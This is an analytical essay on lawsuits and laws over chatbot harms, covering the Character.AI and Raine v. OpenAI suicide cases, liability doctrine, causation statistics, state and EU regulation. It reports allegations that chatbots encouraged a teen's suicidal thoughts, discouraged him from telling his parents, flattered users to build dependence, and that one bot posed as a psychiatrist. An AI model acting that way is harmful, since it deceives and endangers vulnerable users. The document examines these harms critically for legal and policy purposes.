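Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Character.AI likened the case to failed lawsuits over songs, films and video games. In a court filing quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), it argued that the First Amendment, the American constitution's guarantee of free speech, barred the claims. It also argued that product liability law does not apply to a service or to ideas, and that Garcia had not identified any legal duty the company owed.

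Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case in May 2025. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". She also allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. This was an early ruling by one trial judge, so it does not bind other courts, and she could have changed her mind after hearing the evidence.

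She never had to decide, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) lists further settlements in New York, Colorado and Texas. The families avoided years of litigation, but no jury examined how the app worked or whether it had contributed to the deaths.

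Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, makes seven claims. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. The other three are unfair business practices, wrongful death and a survival action, which seeks compensation for what Adam suffered before he died.

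OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In a statement issued the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company promised to present its case in a way that respected the complexity of the families' situations.

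The 100 referrals support both sides. They show that ChatGPT repeatedly suggested help, but also that the software kept detecting danger and the conversations continued. To weigh them, a jury would need to know what else the chatbot wrote and how many messages about suicide received no such advice.

In February 2026 a judge placed *Raine* and 11 other cases under joint management. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it, according to the order in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order also paused the cases until a new judge took over. The Raines probably had the most to lose from a delay, since they had sued first. Joint management lets one judge decide the questions the cases share, but each family must still prove its own case, unlike in a class action.

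The number of cases has grown quickly. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported about two dozen in July, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the lawyers who will lead the cases. The families were still arguing their cases in San Francisco on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

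### Defects, warnings and free speech

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits compared with a feasible safer design. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to justify the design.

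The petition that led to the coordinated cases alleges that several features of ChatGPT cause psychological dependence, including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like manners, flattery, efforts to prolong the conversation and constant availability. The trials support the complaints about human-like manners and flattery better than the one about memory, but none lasted longer than a month, and the plaintiffs describe much heavier use.

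In tests, GPT-5.4 reinforced delusions far less often than GPT-4o, which could help the plaintiffs show that a safer design was possible. But OpenAI could answer that GPT-5.4 did not exist when the harm occurred. The plaintiffs would therefore need evidence of changes the company could have made at the time, such as ending certain conversations or delaying a release for further tests.

For strict liability to apply, a court generally has to accept that a chatbot is a product. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If a court agrees, the plaintiffs have to prove that the company was careless. The Raines have also pleaded negligence, so such a ruling would make their case harder but would not end it.

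A company can also be liable for failing to warn about a risk that it knew or should have known about and that users would not recognise. The plaintiff must normally show that a proper warning would have made a difference. This may be difficult, because in the experiments on flattery, labelling a reply as AI-written did not weaken its influence. A warning to parents that ChatGPT might discuss suicide with their child for months could have had more effect, since parents can take away the child's phone.

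The free-speech defence applies to all of these claims. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, a critic of the lawsuits argues that creators should not be liable for harmful behaviour by a tiny fraction of their audience. Publishers have won many cases on this ground, and rightly, because publishing a sad novel would otherwise be legally risky. But unlike a novelist, who writes one text for everybody and never learns that a particular reader is suicidal, a chatbot writes to one person, often just after that person has described their state of mind.

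Even if chatbot output counts as speech, the Constitution does not protect all speech. The law professor Mary Anne Franks told Bloomberg Government that some states make it a crime to tell someone to kill themselves. Separating design from content, as Judge Conway's ruling requires, is harder. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. Flattery results from training, which is a design choice, but it reaches the user only as words, so plaintiffs can call it design and companies can call it content.

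Internet companies often rely on another defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply here because OpenAI itself publishes ChatGPT's output. His argument is strong where the model composed the harmful reply, but weaker where it repeated another website's text.

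Responsibility is even less certain when a user harms someone else. A widow has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI answered that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow rejected the company's First Amendment defence in her reply, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If she wins on the duty to warn, chatbot companies will have a strong reason to monitor private conversations more closely.

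### Proof for a group and proof for one person

O'Neil has pointed out that researchers can often prove algorithmic harm across a group without being able to prove it for any one member. Imagine that 100,000 people in crisis use a chatbot with a dangerous fault, and that 1,300 of them attempt suicide. A careful study shows that without the fault there would have been 1,000 attempts. The fault has then caused 300 attempts, but the study cannot identify which ones:

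chance that the fault caused a given attempt = (1,300 − 1,000) / 1,300 = 23 per cent

Civil courts generally ask whether the fault more likely than not caused the harm, which means a chance above 50 per cent. On the statistics alone, all 1,300 claims would fail and the company would pay nothing for the 300 attempts it caused. If the fault had raised the number to 2,100, the chance would be 52 per cent and all 2,100 claims could succeed, including the 1,000 from people who would have attempted suicide anyway. To meet the threshold, the fault must more than double the risk, and few of the effects measured in trials of chatbots are anywhere near that large.

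The calculation also assumes that the chatbot prevented no attempts. If it prevented 200 and caused 500, the total would still be 1,300, but the chance that it caused any one person's attempt would be 500 out of 1,300, or 38 per cent. Comparing only the totals would therefore understate both the harm and the benefit.

A court could in theory make the company pay each victim 23 per cent of their loss, totalling the cost of 300 attempts if the losses were equal. Courts rarely do this, because it means paying many people whom the company did not injure and underpaying the rest.

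Evidence about an individual case can help a plaintiff more than statistics, and chatbots leave a lot of it. The Raines have their son's conversations, whereas Wysocki could not see how her pupils' marks had produced her score. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died after using ChatGPT, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. Mathias had written about a "flourishing mind" on the back of a painting. This suggests that the chats influenced his thinking, but it does not establish whether he or ChatGPT introduced the idea, or whether he would have lived without the chats.

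In California, plaintiffs can prove causation by showing that the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if there were other causes. The claim fails if the same harm would have happened without that conduct. Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore do not settle his case, and may have made him more vulnerable to a bad reply. The plaintiffs must also overcome courts' traditional reluctance to hold one party responsible for another person's suicide.

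### When states sue

A state can avoid much of this difficulty by suing over what a company told the public. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that their main charge is that OpenAI had no basis for telling people, especially parents, that its products were safe. The attorneys general cite the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI chose for its app, safety measures that users can easily get round, and flattery that they describe as a way to build dependence. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

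In such a case, a state mainly has to show that the company's statements or practices were deceptive or unfair. It doesn't need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Unlike outside researchers, the state's lawyers can also demand internal documents. OpenAI will probably dispute what its promises meant, since "safe" can mean safer than before or safe for most people.

Other claims do not require proof that a chatbot caused psychological harm. A mother and her two children filed a proposed class action on 13 October over OpenAI's collection of children's data. If the company collected the data unlawfully, every child in the group has much the same complaint, however the chatbot affected them. Pennsylvania's medical board has sued Character.AI over a chatbot called "Emilie" that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry, according to JCOTS, the Virginia commission. The state can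 argue that this amounts to practising medicine without a licence even if no patient got worse.

Recent verdicts against social media companies suggest that both kinds of lawsuit can succeed. JCOTS cites a $375 million verdict against Meta in New Mexico for misleading the public about safety, and a California verdict that held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design. But the features at issue in social media cases, such as endless scrolling, are easier to separate from anyone's speech than a chatbot's replies are.

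### What European law requires

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or techniques that work below a person's awareness. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

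These conditions fit a planned fraud better than a habit that a chatbot learned from users' ratings. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a French law clinic, and BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, argue that the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological damage. The Act's preamble mentions psychological health, so the problem is probably more that such damage is hard to prove than that the definition leaves it out. The ban would be hard to apply to a chatbot that makes a million people slightly less willing to apologise, because no single user suffers significant harm.

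The clinic tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI and found problems in each. Replika had strong safeguards but encouraged dependence. Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content. My AI raised concerns even though it restricted some features for young people. The clinic considers the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices outdated for such products, and wants the planned Digital Fairness Act to ban addictive features and exploitative personalisation.

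In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million under data protection law because the company had no valid legal basis for processing users' data, its privacy policy was inadequate and its age checks were weak. The authority did not have to show that Replika had made anyone dependent on it.

The revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for individuals to claim compensation. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person can claim for medically recognised damage to their psychological health. They must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. If technical complexity makes the defect or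 the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

This partly provides the lighter burden of proof that the clinic recommends. A plaintiff in Paris would not have to argue over whether ChatGPT is a product, as one in San Francisco does. But the directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own, so someone who asked for too low a salary on a chatbot's advice could not use it. It also does not remove the difficulty with statistical harm, because a 23 per cent chance is too low to be called "likely".

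### New laws in American states

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to take precautions whether or not anyone has been harmed. They must have a procedure to prevent their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break. It must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

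JCOTS counted about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, and 16 of those bills had become law by the end of July. Many resemble SB 243. They typically require regular reminders that the chatbot is not human, a procedure for users in crisis, safety reports and extra protection for minors. The state's attorney general usually enforces them.

The laws also have similar weaknesses. They exempt many products, such as customer-service chatbots, smart speakers and video game characters, and terms like "reasonable efforts" leave companies guessing how much they must do. Several child-safety groups withdrew their support from SB 243 after the legislature added exemptions at the industry's request. No technical agency can clarify the wording, and attorneys general have many other consumer problems to handle.

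Laws that cover only "companion" chatbots may also miss much of the harm. JCOTS concluded that separating companions from general assistants makes little sense for policy, because people use both for company. Most of the recent lawsuits concern ChatGPT, which supports that view. One of the two bills that JCOTS examined defined a companion partly by whether it retains information from earlier conversations. That definition could cover ChatGPT with memory on but not with memory off, although memory made little difference to attachment in the trials.

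Illinois and Connecticut have audit laws due in 2027. These audits will reveal more if auditors have to test the app that people use, in long conversations and with memory switched on.

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. The House of Representatives had approved one bill, the KIDS Act, which would require reminders and crisis information for minors. Another proposal, the SAFE BOTs Act, would stop states from regulating the same matters. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit their effects on children. Such an inquiry collects information and does not decide whether a company has broken the law.

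The federal government has also tried to restrain the states. A White House executive order discouraged them from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child safety. JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors for this reason, so the emphasis on children reflects politics as well as evidence about who is at risk. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) describes how xAI and the US Justice Department went to court over Colorado's AI law.

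Other countries have considered intervening more directly. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require providers of human-like chatbots to remind users to pause after two hours and to have a person take over if someone threatened suicide. A takeover would give users in danger human help, but it depends on the provider monitoring every conversation.

### Choice, privacy and age limits

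Adults can reasonably object that the state should not decide how friendly their chatbot may be. They may enjoy a flirtatious companion or want encouragement instead of criticism, and most of them will come to no harm. JCOTS proposes a compromise in which the standard version avoids flattery, romance and claims to human feelings, and adults with an account can choose something else. Adults would keep the choice but have to make it deliberately. This would protect only some users, since more than half of the participants in one experiment preferred the flattering chatbot when they could compare.

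Privacy conflicts more sharply with safety. The Virginia Senate's bill, SB 796, would have required operators to try to notify the emergency services within 24 hours if a user showed signs of a mental-health crisis. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Among a million users, that is 1,500 people. Software that found all of them but wrongly flagged one in 200 of the rest would also report nearly 5,000 people by mistake. Some people would get a visit from the police because of a novel they were writing, and others would stop telling the chatbot how they felt. Mistakenly showing a user a helpline number does much less damage.

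Age limits create a similar conflict. A company that has duties only towards users it knows to be minors has a reason not to find out users' ages. If a law requires it to check, adults may have to show identification before discussing an illness or their sexuality, and JCOTS warns that the company may collect more data about children. The proposed federal GUARD Act would require age checks for companion chatbots and ban minors from using them. Virginia's House bill would have barred minors from companion chatbots that were merely capable of encouraging self-harm or illegal activity, which almost any language model can be made to do with enough prompting. A rule that broad could also prevent pupils from using a homework tutor that remembers what they have learned.

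Free speech protections also limit what legislators can require. Courts may treat a ban on certain replies as censorship, and users can argue that they have a right to read those replies. JCOTS therefore recommends regulating design, for example by banning obstacles to leaving a chat or deleting an account. Such a rule interferes less with what a chatbot may say and is easier to check. Limits on flattery are more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because an inspector would have to read replies and judge whether the praise was deserved.

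The evidence for particular design rules is also thin. JCOTS acknowledges that few studies establish a causal link between design features and harm across the population. Break reminders every two or three hours are based more on common sense than on trials. JCOTS still recommends acting now, because voluntary promises by social media companies largely failed and the companies withheld information that would have helped researchers. That argument is most convincing for requiring companies to report incidents and give outsiders access, which would be useful even if the harm turned out to be rare. It is weaker for detailed design rules, which legislators should be ready to drop if they don't work.

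SB 796 would have required operators with at least 500,000 monthly users to report to the attorney general, within 15 days, any death, suicide attempt, severe injury or psychiatric emergency linked to their chatbot. Such reports would be far more useful if they also gave the model version, whether memory was on, and how many people had used the product. The number of users matters because ten suicide attempts among 500,000 users call for a different response than ten among a billion.
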